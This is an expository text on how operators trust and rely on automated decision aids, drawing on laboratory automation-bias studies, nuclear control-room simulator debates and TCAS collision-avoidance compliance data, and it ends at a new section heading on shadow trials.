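Experience with an aid can correct a misleading figure, but only if operators learn when the aid was wrong. In Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people identified pictures they had seen before, with advice from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. After each of 40 attempts, they learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100. On average, right advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Trust ended higher for the more reliable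 aids. Wrong advice lowered trust less when people had ignored it and answered correctly.

An aid in service may be wrong so rarely that operators have little chance to learn this way. Experimenters can't easily reproduce such rare errors, because they have to plant enough wrong advice to measure w. Operators who meet several errors in an hour will become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the measured values of w may be too low for a highly reliable aid.

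Trust and reliance can also diverge. The students in Skitka's study underestimated how often their aid gave correct instructions (about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent), yet they followed most of its wrong ones. Knowing the true figure would have raised their opinion of the aid without helping them to recognise its mistakes.

Suppose that operators in the invented case hear that the aid outperformed people in the simulator, and so accept its advice more often. Acceptance rises from 80 to 95 per cent when the advice is right and from 60 to 90 per cent when it is wrong. Joint success rises slightly overall, from 89.3 to 89.8 per cent, but falls from 20 to 5 per cent when the aid is wrong. If the aid is right only 80 per cent of the time in service, because its data were cleaner in the simulator, the same change in acceptance lowers joint success from 81.6 to 80.4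 per cent. This increase in acceptance improves the average only if the aid is right more than about 87 per cent of the time in service.

When an aid leaves no time to check its advice, as when it warns pilots of an imminent collision, obeying at once may still be best. When operators do have time, developers should tell them where the aid fails as well as how often it succeeds. They could have told Layton's pilots, for example, that the program treated forecasts as certain. In the invented case, if such information cut the acceptance of wrong advice from 60 to 20 per cent without affecting the acceptance of right advice, joint success would rise to 91.3 per cent. It would help less with problems that the aid fails to report, because operators then have no advice to question and must find the problem themselves.

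## From laboratory tasks to full control rooms

Much of the evidence on how people respond to an automated aid's mistakes comes from students doing simplified tasks, as in Skitka's joystick experiments. Field data would best show whether licensed operators behave the same way, but few aids have failed often enough in service to provide enough data. Researchers can instead repeat the test in a different simulator. If a finding from a simplified task disappears in a full-scope simulator with professional crews, at least one of the two results predicts real operation poorly.

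One influential claim that researchers have checked this way is that more automation helps operators while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. Their results conflict, and they disagree about why.

### A spacecraft life-support task

AutoCAMS is a microworld that simulates the life-support system of a remote space capsule. The system keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a fault occurs, such as a valve sticking open. An alarm then lights up, and the operator must work out which of nine faults has occurred and order the right repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected part by hand. Meanwhile, the operator must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears.

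Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students on this task and divided them into four equal groups. One group had no aid. The other three had aids that diagnosed each fault but differed in how much of the remaining work they automated. The simplest gave only the diagnosis, the next also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated carried out those actions once the student had confirmed them.

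The students worked through five 40-minute blocks, each with six faults. Those with aids used them in the middle three blocks and worked by hand in the first and last. The aids correctly diagnosed all 18 faults in those three blocks, but misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block. Manzey and colleagues had warned the students to check every diagnosis against the instrument readings.

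| Aid | Time to order the right repair | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the false diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 143 s | 43% |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 138 s | 50% |
| Diagnosis, list and execution | 20.9 s | 103 s | 36% |

While the aids worked, students who had them identified nearly all the faults, compared with 91 per cent for those without. On the fault with the false diagnosis, 13 of the 14 students without an aid were right, but 18 of the 42 with one followed the false diagnosis. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2 per cent of the time. At these rates, an aid that gave a false diagnosis more than about 20 per cent of the time would lead to fewer correct diagnoses overall than having no aid.

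Greater automation did not make students more likely to follow the false diagnosis. The rate was lowest with the most automated aid, which carried out the actions itself, although a single student changes these percentages by seven points. In the last block, when everyone worked by hand again, students who had used this aid controlled the oxygen slightly worse than in the first block, whereas those with the other aids had improved with practice. Manzey and colleagues describe this effect as weak.

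Eleven of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, while the students who caught the error slowed down. In a second experiment, with 88 students and the most automated aid, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation just after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who had followed a false diagnosis, five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen.

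The error rate varied widely even within this microworld. With the same aid, 36 per cent of students followed its first false diagnosis in one experiment and 20 per cent in the other. Two earlier studies of similar design found 21 and 75 per cent. Among students who had already seen the aid fail once, only 5 per cent followed a later false diagnosis. These experiments are good evidence that an aid can lead people into errors they would otherwise avoid, but they don't provide a rate that a developer could apply elsewhere.

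### The trade-off claim

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. As automation increased, routine performance clearly improved and workload less clearly fell. However, operators performed worse after the automation failed, and they had poorer situation awareness, which is how well they know what the system is doing and will do next. The researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

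The analysis measured each effect with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the automation levels with the order of the results:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on results)

A tau of 1 means results rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means they fell every time. Results that did not differ significantly counted as ties. If an experiment compared three levels, and results were significantly worse at the most automated level but did not differ significantly between the other two, tau would be −2/√(3 × 2), or −0.82.

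Tau therefore measures how consistently results follow the degree of automation, not how large the differences are. An aid can score 1 whether it saves one second or ten minutes. A study too small to detect a real difference scores 0, the same as a large study of an aid that has no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students. Routine performance improved with automation in only one of the four, a study of airline pilots. In the other three, the scores were 0 for air traffic controllers, 0 for one group of military personnel, and −0.816 for another military group, who were working outside their own field. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the trade-off has little support in complex work. The zeros are weak evidence against it, however, because some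 of these studies were tiny. One military study had six participants, and the other had three per level of automation.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence comes from an experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in 2002, which they report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator with a computerised procedure system, which helps operators carry out written procedures step by step. Each crew worked through four scenarios, one by hand and three with increasing degrees of automation.

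A scenario began with a routine test of the reactor's pressure relief valves. One valve stuck open, so the automation could not go on to the next step. The crew was supposed to isolate the stuck valve by closing another one. A further fault, such as a leak, then activated the relief system. Later, the reactor shut down automatically and the relief system opened again. Each time, the crew had to deal with the stuck valve quickly to keep the reactor from losing coolant.

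The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The operators' own ratings did fit the trade-off. As automation increased, operators reported poorer cooperation with it and more difficulty following the work, and both trends were statistically significant.

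Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe three other full-scope simulator studies, which add less:

- In another 2002 experiment, at the French electricity company EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after a failure, on workload or on awareness. The reported statistics imply only six participants. They worked alone, and most were engineers, although a table in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators.
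- In 2009, automation at Halden brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with failures. Experts flagged 17 occasions on which the operators had probably lost track of events, but Jamieson and Skraaning report that the expected loss of performance was absent. They had no lower degree of automation to compare it with.
- In 1998, experts classified six Halden scenarios as having high or low automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm this from records of the automatic equipment, they could justify almost any classification by changing how they counted.

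The 1998 study raises a problem for the trade-off claim itself. In a microworld, three versions of one aid can be clearly ranked by how much they automate. A real plant has hundreds of automatic devices, so adding one may not move the plant along any single scale. If it doesn't, a prediction based on "more automation" is hard to apply.

### What failed, and for whom

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that the experiment with licensed crews did not test their claim. Their main objection is that a valve failed while the crews' aid, the procedure system, kept working. They wanted the system to suggest a wrong step or suddenly become unavailable. An aid that keeps working during a plant fault may well help the crew manage the fault.

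The objection is largely right, but it is too broad if it excludes faults that begin outside the automation. The MCAS crashes, for example, began with a false sensor reading. The stuck valve also stopped the procedure system, so the crews had to take over some of its work. But when a procedure stops, the crew has a reason to look for a problem, whereas AutoCAMS gave students a false diagnosis that looked like the correct ones. The Halden experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether crews would notice wrong advice.

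Jamieson and Skraaning also reclassified their results. In their earlier table, they listed the crews' task performance as routine, but by 2020 they treated it as performance after a failure and said the study had no routine measure. Wickens and colleagues object that without both measures, the experiment cannot show whether automation helps in one condition and harms in the other.

They also criticise the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A crew could also have been confused during the scenario but understood the situation by the end, when the questions came. In the measure's defence, the stuck valve mattered throughout the scenario, and stopping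 the simulation to ask questions would have disturbed the work, but the rise in awareness is still the least convincing result.

The small number of crews is a more ordinary weakness. With eight crews, a comparison of two degrees of automation has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is nearly 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the chance is about 23 per cent. In their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the power of this larger analysis at 94 per cent. This result makes a large effect in these scenarios unlikely, but it does not change what failed in them.

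Wickens and colleagues think the operators' ratings deserved more weight. The ratings could reflect dislike of an unfamiliar system, but professional operators may also sense that they would struggle on a worse day. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, but they are a good reason to run a harder test.

Professional expertise alone probably doesn't explain the conflict, because professionals in a realistic simulator also showed the trade-off when the aid was wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which airline pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Accurate aids improved the pilots' decisions. Inaccurate aids made their decisions worse than they were with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice, and the loss was greater when the aid recommended actions as well as identifying the ice. This is the study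 of pilots in Jamieson and Skraaning's table, which gives its routine result but leaves the failure column blank.

Skitka found that students were no less likely to miss problems when they worked in pairs, but teamwork might still help control room crews, who have assigned roles and train together. Their working rules may matter even more. In one test of a computerised nuclear procedure, the system sometimes showed a green check mark for a condition that the plant had not met. Unlicensed participants at a training centre did not notice. In a follow-up at a power plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as their written rules and training required. Such checking can add to the shift supervisor's workload, so an aid intended to save effort may save less than expected.

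Other research partly supports each side. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload in railway signalling fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted conditions. Performance was also most consistent at the highest level of automation. But disrupted traffic, like a stuck valve, is a problem in the system that the automation controls, not necessarily a failure of the automation.

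Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, examined workload and trust in a simulated nuclear plant. Neither measure can show whether operators would catch a wrong instruction. Halden's current programme, which runs to 2026, studies failures of automation in simulations of small modular reactors. These studies may get closer to the relevant kind of failure, but some test single operators rather than crews.

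The evidence so far does not show that licensed crews are immune to the trade-off, but designers cannot assume from experiments on students that adding automation to a control room will make crews worse at handling plant faults. The most useful next experiment would give licensed crews a procedure system that occasionally gives plausible but wrong guidance, and measure routine performance in the same runs.

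### The choice of human baseline

The result of a matched-scenario comparison can depend on who takes part. Suppose a diagnostic aid is right 96 per cent of the time, students working by hand are right 90 per cent of the time, and licensed crews are right 99 per cent of the time. The aid would outperform the students but not the crews. Homola's comparison had some of this problem, since most of its participants had never been controllers.

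When people supervise the aid, using students can instead make it look more dangerous than it is. Suppose students accept 45 per cent of its wrong diagnoses and crews accept 5 per cent. For simplicity, assume both groups accept every correct diagnosis and find the right answer whenever they reject a wrong one.

| | Students | Licensed crews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by hand | 90% | 99% |
| Correct with the aid | 98.2% | 99.8% |
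| Correct when the aid is wrong | 55% | 95% |

A developer who tested only students would estimate the aid's benefit at 8.2 percentage points instead of 0.8, about ten times too high. They would also greatly overestimate how often operators fail to catch the aid's errors. These mistakes don't cancel out, because the first concerns ordinary work and the second concerns the rare cases that may cause an accident.

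Comparing students in a microworld with crews in a full-scope simulator changes both the people and the equipment, so it cannot show which caused a difference in results. Students would need long training to operate a full control room, but licensed operators can quickly learn a microworld. *HUNTER Procedure Performance Predictor* mentions that researchers have used Rancor, a simplified nuclear simulator, with both groups. If operators caught an aid's errors in Rancor and students did not, expertise would be the likely reason. If both groups missed the errors in Rancor but crews caught them in a full-scope simulator, the equipment, the team or the control room's procedures would be a more likely explanation.

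### When two simulators agree

Full-scope simulators also differ. The NRC's *A Formalized Approach for the Collection of HRA Data* (HRA is human reliability analysis) warns that findings from one nuclear simulator study often don't apply well to others, because plants and study designs differ. It proposes measuring how close each crew came to the boundary between success and failure. If a crew has 30 minutes to start emergency cooling and takes 24, it has used 80 per cent of the available time. Researchers can compare that percentage with one from a plant where crews have 20 minutes. The measure also distinguishes crews when all of them succeed, which helps when a study has only eight crews.

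A result that holds in two very different simulators probably does not depend on the display, participants or task in one of them. It is therefore more likely to hold in real operation, particularly if it concerns the direction of an effect, such as whether wrong advice makes people less accurate. But comparing the results can't reveal an error that both simulators share, such as the extra alertness of operators who expect something to go wrong.

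Experience with the aid is another shared problem. Manzey and colleagues note that reliance on automation and loss of skill usually develop over months or years, while their experiments lasted hours. The Halden crews met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so they had reason to expect it after the first. The comparison with plant records in the 1980s also suggested that experienced operators can respond several times faster in a simulator than in a plant, so two full-scope simulators could produce similar response times that are both much too short.

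When simulator studies disagree, the one with the less realistic control room is sometimes the better guide. A developer may want to know whether operators will catch a plausible but false diagnosis. The full-scope experiment with a stuck valve reproduces the operators and the plant but doesn't include a false diagnosis. The AutoCAMS experiment does include one, but it uses students and a much simpler system. Neither experiment provides a usable error rate for licensed crews, but AutoCAMS is better evidence that operators can miss a false diagnosis.

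## Collision avoidance: predicted and recorded performance

Some aids have been in service long enough for researchers to compare a simulator's predictions with records of real use. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is probably the best example. It tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close, and the United States has required it on certain commercial aircraft since 1993. Analysts use simulations to predict how much TCAS reduces the risk of collision, and radar stations record how pilots respond to its advice.

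TCAS exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second to find their distance and height. It first gives a traffic alert, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

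### Predicting the reduction in risk

Near mid-air collisions are too rare for analysts to test a new version of TCAS by waiting for them. Instead, they use an encounter model based on radar records of how often aircraft meet at different heights, speeds and angles, and how they climb, descend and turn as they approach each other. A computer draws a large number of close encounters from the model and simulates each one twice, with the same starting positions and planned movements, once without TCAS and once with it. The analysts weight the encounters by how often they occur in service, then calculate:

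risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system / probability without it

A near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If 1,000 encounters produce 200 near collisions without TCAS and 20 with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. TCAS may have caused some of those 20 by moving aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. For example, it might have failed to prevent 15 and caused the other five.

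TCAS only gives advice, so the simulation must also model how the pilot responds. The standard model, from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, assumes that pilots start to respond after five seconds and then accelerate vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. From level flight, an aircraft would take another 3.1 seconds to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

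The prediction is sensitive to this model. For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 25 seconds before they meet. TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, both at 1,500 feet per minute. The first crew responds as the model assumes and climbs about 460 feet in that time. The vertical distance between the aircraft when they pass then depends on how the second crew responds.

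| Second crew's response | Height change | Vertical distance when they pass |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 460 feet down | 920 feet |
| Starts after 10 seconds instead of 5 | 340 feet down | 800 feet |
| Descends at only 500 feet per minute | 160 feet down | 620 feet |
| None | 0 | 460 feet |
| Climbs instead | 460 feet up | 0 |

A crew that ignores TCAS advice still benefits from the other crew's manoeuvre, but a crew that does the opposite of what TCAS advises cancels out that benefit. Even then, a collision can still be avoided, because TCAS can change its advice during an encounter.

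In one set of 500,000 simulated encounters in which both crews responded to their advisories, the current version of TCAS, 7.1, had a risk ratio of 0.0159, which means it reduced the risk by a factor of about 63. *Airborne collision avoidance system*, a guidance page from the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL, estimates that the reduction in Europe is a factor of about five. Crews who do not respond as the simulation assumed could account for much of this difference.

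In an invented example, only one of two aircraft has TCAS. The risk ratio is 0.1 if its crew follow the advice and 1 if they ignore it. If 60 per cent of crews comply, the overall ratio is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.46. The same advice then prevents about half of near collisions, instead of the nine-tenths it would prevent if every crew complied.

### How pilots respond in service

An aircraft's transponder reports each advisory to radar stations on the ground, so analysts can check whether the aircraft then moved as TCAS had instructed. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) did this for EUROCONTROL in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to examine 1,176 first advisories that had lasted at least eight seconds. In an earlier article on the same data, *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and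 Michalski (2020) counted one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years.

Michalski and Drozdowski graded the responses in two ways. The strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed TCAS required. The other method compared it with the speed a pilot could have reached by then, given the delay and acceleration that ICAO assumes.

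| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Method allowing for delay and acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The two methods' results differ most for opposite responses, which are the most dangerous kind. Suppose TCAS tells the crew to climb while the aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute. If the pilot responds exactly as ICAO assumes, the aircraft will still be descending at about 550 feet per minute eight seconds later. The strict method counts this as an opposite response, while the other method counts it as following the advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that the strict method finds too many opposite responses, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, now recommends the other method.

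Even under the more generous method, barely half of crews responded as the standard model assumes. The figure was little different after twelve seconds, at 54 per cent. Most crews who had responded weakly or not at all to a climb or descend advisory were still doing so four seconds later if the advisory remained active.

Crews followed about two-thirds of advisories to level off but only about a third of those to climb or descend. Compliance was lowest among crews in level flight. Of 38 such crews that received a TCAS advisory to climb or descend, only two responded as the standard model assumes, while 11 responded weakly, 24 made no measurable response and one went the wrong way. These numbers are small, and radar measures vertical speed imprecisely, but the model was usually wrong even in level flight, its simplest case.

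The newest US figures come from an accident hearing in August 2025, which was told that pilots comply with 65 per cent of advisories to climb and 70 per cent of those to descend, according to The Air Current, an aviation news site. An earlier estimate from US radar data was lower, at 41 and 59 per cent. Pilots may have improved, but the analysts may also have graded responses differently, and the European results show how much grading can change the figures. For the same reason, the figures do not show that American pilots comply more than European ones.

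US compliance with climb advisories falls to 30 per cent below 2,000 feet. Pilots at that height are often taking off or landing, and US rules let them disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and judge that they are safe. Some crews who did not comply may therefore have made a reasonable decision. But a pilot can look at the wrong aircraft, and radar data cannot show which one the pilot saw.

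Pilots report following advisories more often than the radar data show. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15 per cent of advisories. The most common reason, given in 45 per cent of these cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft. Some pilots who responded too weakly probably believed that they had complied.

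A simulator study came closer to the US field data. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of simulated runs. This suggests that pilots do not always perform much better in simulators than at work, unlike the nuclear operators of the 1980s, who seemed to. The agreement may be partly luck, because the result again depends on the measure used. On average, the same pilots complied for 96.6 per cent of the time that an advisory was active.

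### Putting recorded responses into the prediction

Analysts can replace the standard pilot with recorded responses by averaging the risk ratio over the different kinds:

overall risk ratio = sum over all responses of (share of crews × risk ratio for that response)

Suppose the ratio is 0.1 for crews who follow the advice or respond more strongly than advised, 0.4 for those who respond too weakly, 1 for those who don't respond and 3 for those who do the opposite. With the shares from the more generous European method, the overall ratio is 0.30. With those from the strict method, it is about 1.2, so TCAS would appear to cause more near collisions than it prevented. The aircraft flew the same paths in both cases. A prediction based on field data can therefore be badly wrong if analysts misclassify what operators did.

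An average over all advisories has another weakness, because most advisories do not concern a likely collision. About two-thirds are instructions to level off, which TCAS typically gives when two aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards heights 1,000 feet apart, where they would have levelled off safely anyway. Recorded responses are worse when the crew need to climb or descend. Using the European shares for climb advisories alone raises the overall ratio in the invented case from 0.30 to about 0.51.

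Compliance can also be lowest where the danger is greatest. Londner and Moss point out in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that the usual pilot models ignore the features of each encounter that affect how pilots respond, which can make simulations underestimate the risk. If two equally common kinds of encounter have compliance of 30 and 90 per cent, the average is 60 per cent, which gave a ratio of 0.46 in the first invented case. But if 80 per cent of near collisions would occur in the encounters with low compliance, the ratio is 0.62.

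Michalski and Drozdowski checked whether poor responses affected how far apart aircraft passed. They selected encounters in which the aircraft came within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. Under the strict method, aircraft whose crews followed a descend advisory passed 407 feet apart vertically on average, compared with 295 feet when the response was too weak and 60 feet when it was in the opposite direction. These averages are in the expected order but come from only four, twelve and two aircraft respectively.

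### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. Near Überlingen in southern Germany, it was converging at 36,000 feet with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two. TCAS alerted both crews to the traffic 50 seconds before the aircraft collided.

Seven seconds later, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. TCAS issued a climb command to the same crew and a descend command to the 757 crew, according to cockpit recordings described in AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the 757 crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing everyone on board.

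MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the German investigators' conclusion that the collision would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS. But the Tupolev crew had no clear rule to follow. The TCAS pilot's guide described the system as a back-up to air traffic control, which a pilot could reasonably read as putting the controller first. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators also found ICAO's rules ambiguous, and that national regulators had interpreted them differently.

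A simulated pilot who only receives advice from TCAS cannot make this mistake. To reveal the problem, the simulation would also have needed a controller who might give the opposite instruction and a realistic chance that the crew would obey it.

In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a controller gave one crew an instruction that contradicted TCAS. According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, they missed each other by 35 feet. Japan published its report eleven days after the Überlingen collision and asked ICAO to settle which instruction had priority. In November 2003, ICAO amended its rules so that a TCAS advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction.

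Engineers also changed the software, and EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017) lists two main changes in version 7.1. TCAS became better at reversing its advice during an encounter, which matters when one crew goes the wrong way. It also began to say "level off" instead of a less clear instruction to adjust vertical speed, after some crews had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster.

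These improvements would hardly have shown in a simulation where every pilot complied. With both crews responding, the risk ratio in the 500,000 encounters fell only from 0.0161 to 0.0159. The new version also reduced the risk under every other simulated combination of equipment and pilot response, in some cases substantially. Developers who tested it only with the standard pilot response could have concluded that the revision was not worth the expense.

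### ACAS X

ACAS X is a family of systems intended to succeed TCAS, and ACAS Xa is its version for airliners. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, used simulations to find where they performed badly, and revised them. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes another method, in which engineers specify what they want to avoid and a computer works out when to alert.

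The engineers give each outcome a penalty. In an example from FAA slides, a near mid-air collision has a penalty of 1, an alert 0.01, a reversal of the advice 0.01 and a stronger advisory 0.009. The computer starts with the moment when the aircraft are closest, when the outcome is known, and works backwards in short steps. For each combination of positions and speeds, it finds the action with the lowest expected penalty, including penalties for what may happen later. It stores the results in a table, which the equipment on the aircraft uses during flight.

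With these costs, and ignoring the option to wait, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. If an alert would reduce that probability from 3 to 0.5 per cent, the expected cost falls from 0.03 to 0.015, so the system should alert. If it would reduce the probability from 0.8 to 0.1 per cent, the expected cost rises from 0.008 to 0.011, so the system should not alert. Assigning a higher cost to alerts reduces needless alerts but increases risk. One of the designers told the Flight Safety Foundation that a system could be perfectly safe if it alerted pilots all the time.

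The calculation also depends on how engineers expect pilots to respond. In early versions, they assumed that pilots always respond the same way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warned that safety can suffer when real pilots depart from this assumption. If engineers program the computer for a response after exactly five seconds, it can delay an alert until five seconds is barely enough, leaving no margin for a slower pilot.

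They therefore made the pilot's response uncertain. If a simulated pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding at each second, the average delay is still five seconds, but 16 per cent of pilots take ten seconds or longer. This uncertainty favours earlier alerts in some encounters, and advice that the computer can still strengthen or reverse. Using the human model this way is better than only adding it to the final test, because it changes the design as well as the predicted result.

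If engineers test the table with the same encounter model they used to calculate it, they can miss errors in that model, a risk that also applies to the air traffic agent Mallard and its digital twin. Other researchers reduced this risk for the collision avoidance logic by simulating it on recorded radar data. The FAA planned a flight test for 2013.

ACAS X is expected to give airliners 65 per cent fewer nuisance alerts and a 20 per cent lower risk of collision, according to The Air Current. The fall in nuisance alerts may matter more than it seems, since some studies suggest that pilots respond more readily when false alarms are rarer. In the first invented case, if better advice cut the ratio for compliant crews by 20 per cent, from 0.1 to 0.08, the overall ratio would fall only from 0.46 to 0.45. Raising compliance from 60 to 70 per cent would lower the overall ratio from 0.46 to 0.37.

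No airline records exist to test these predictions. The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, but *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) reported that no manufacturer had applied for certification under it. In 2026 The Air Current reported that the FAA had still not certified a commercial version for aeroplanes. European rules have allowed ACAS Xa since March 2025, but AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) says no operator had deployed it there by June 2026. A product manager at ACSS, which makes TCAS equipment, expected it to reach airliners between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress required it sooner. These reports contradict the International Federation of Airworthiness, which describes the system as already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft.

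The latest evidence on ACAS Xa therefore also comes from simulation. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS gave a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision but no advisory, because it suppresses advisories close to the ground to avoid nuisance alerts. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports that in a simulation of the accident, ACAS Xa gave the traffic alert eight seconds earlier, but would also have given no advisory under its present settings. When investigators lowered the height below which advisories are suppressed to 300 feet above the ground, the simulated risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 per cent.

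That result supports a closer look at the cut-off, but it depends on pilots following the advice. Pilots today follow only 30 per cent of climb advisories below 2,000 feet. If they followed this advice at the same rate, and those who didn't follow it gained nothing, the risk could not fall by more than 30 per cent. Compliance might be higher if pilots could not see the other aircraft, or lower if they were about to land.

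### Why the prediction could be corrected

The standard pilot model assumes a five-second delay and an acceleration of 0.25 g, which give a vertical speed for every moment after an advisory. Analysts could therefore check the model against radar tracks, and they found that it was wrong about many crews. A vaguer assumption, such as "pilots will respond appropriately", would have been almost impossible to check this way. Boeing also made a specific assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS, but it had no service records on the new system to test it against before the first accident.

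TCAS also leaves a better record than most aids. Transponders transmit advisories automatically, so the European data include uneventful encounters that no pilot would have reported. The nuclear researchers of the 1980s had no such record. Radar data do not show why a crew ignored an advisory, so investigators still need interviews or cockpit recordings.

Regulators and manufacturers then introduced the new ICAO rule and version 7.1. Airbus also developed one function that helps crews fly an advisory accurately and another that slows an aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned height, to prevent needless advisories to level off. But Europe did not require version 7.1 until 2015, thirteen years after Überlingen, and the radar data suggest that many crews still respond too weakly.

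The records correct only the part of the prediction that concerns what pilots did. Calculating the risk ratio also requires a modelled estimate of how close the aircraft would have come without TCAS. According to an FAA presentation cited by The Air Current, collision risk has fallen by 90 per cent since the US mandate, thanks in part to TCAS. This is encouraging, but air traffic control changed over the same period, so the figure does not isolate the system's effect.

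Introducing ACAS Xa could interrupt the field record when analysts need it to check the new predictions. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* notes that countries which monitor advisories will have to update the software that interprets transponder messages. If they do this before airlines install ACAS Xa, they can compare pilots' responses to TCAS and ACAS Xa from the new system's first flights.

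## Trials alongside live operation and the regulators' rules

Records of TCAS in service showed that simulations had been inaccurate about how pilots behave, but such records exist only once an aid is in use. Developers can learn some of the same things earlier by moving an aid from the simulator to full service in stages.

| Step | What is real | What is simulated or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of records | Past traffic and weather | The results of the aid's decisions, and operators' reactions to them |
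| Shadow trial | Live data, and operators at work | The same |
| Advisory use with monitoring | Operators' reactions, and the results of advice they follow | The results of advice they reject |
| Staged release | Full use at a few sites | Conditions that occur only at other sites or in other seasons |

Replay needs few resources, and developers can repeat the same difficult morning as often as they like. But an archive may not show when each piece of information arrived. If a flight's new route reached the control centre at 10:05 and the archive stores it with the rest of the flight plan, a program replaying the traffic of 10:00 can use information that nobody had at the time. In a shadow trial, the program receives live data and has to decide with whatever has arrived so far, but nobody carries out its decisions.

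In advisory use, operators see the system's advice and may follow it. Investigators can record each recommendation, the operator's response and the result, much as radar stations do for collision advisories. If someone independently judges which advice was right, investigators can then measure how often operators accept right and wrong advice in real work.

Staged release limits both the harm an aid can do and the evidence it produces. If one site runs for 50 days without a serious problem, then by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one every 17 days. After 90 days without one, the upper limit falls to one every 30 days, which could mean about five a week across 22 similar sites.

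### Working through a shadow trial

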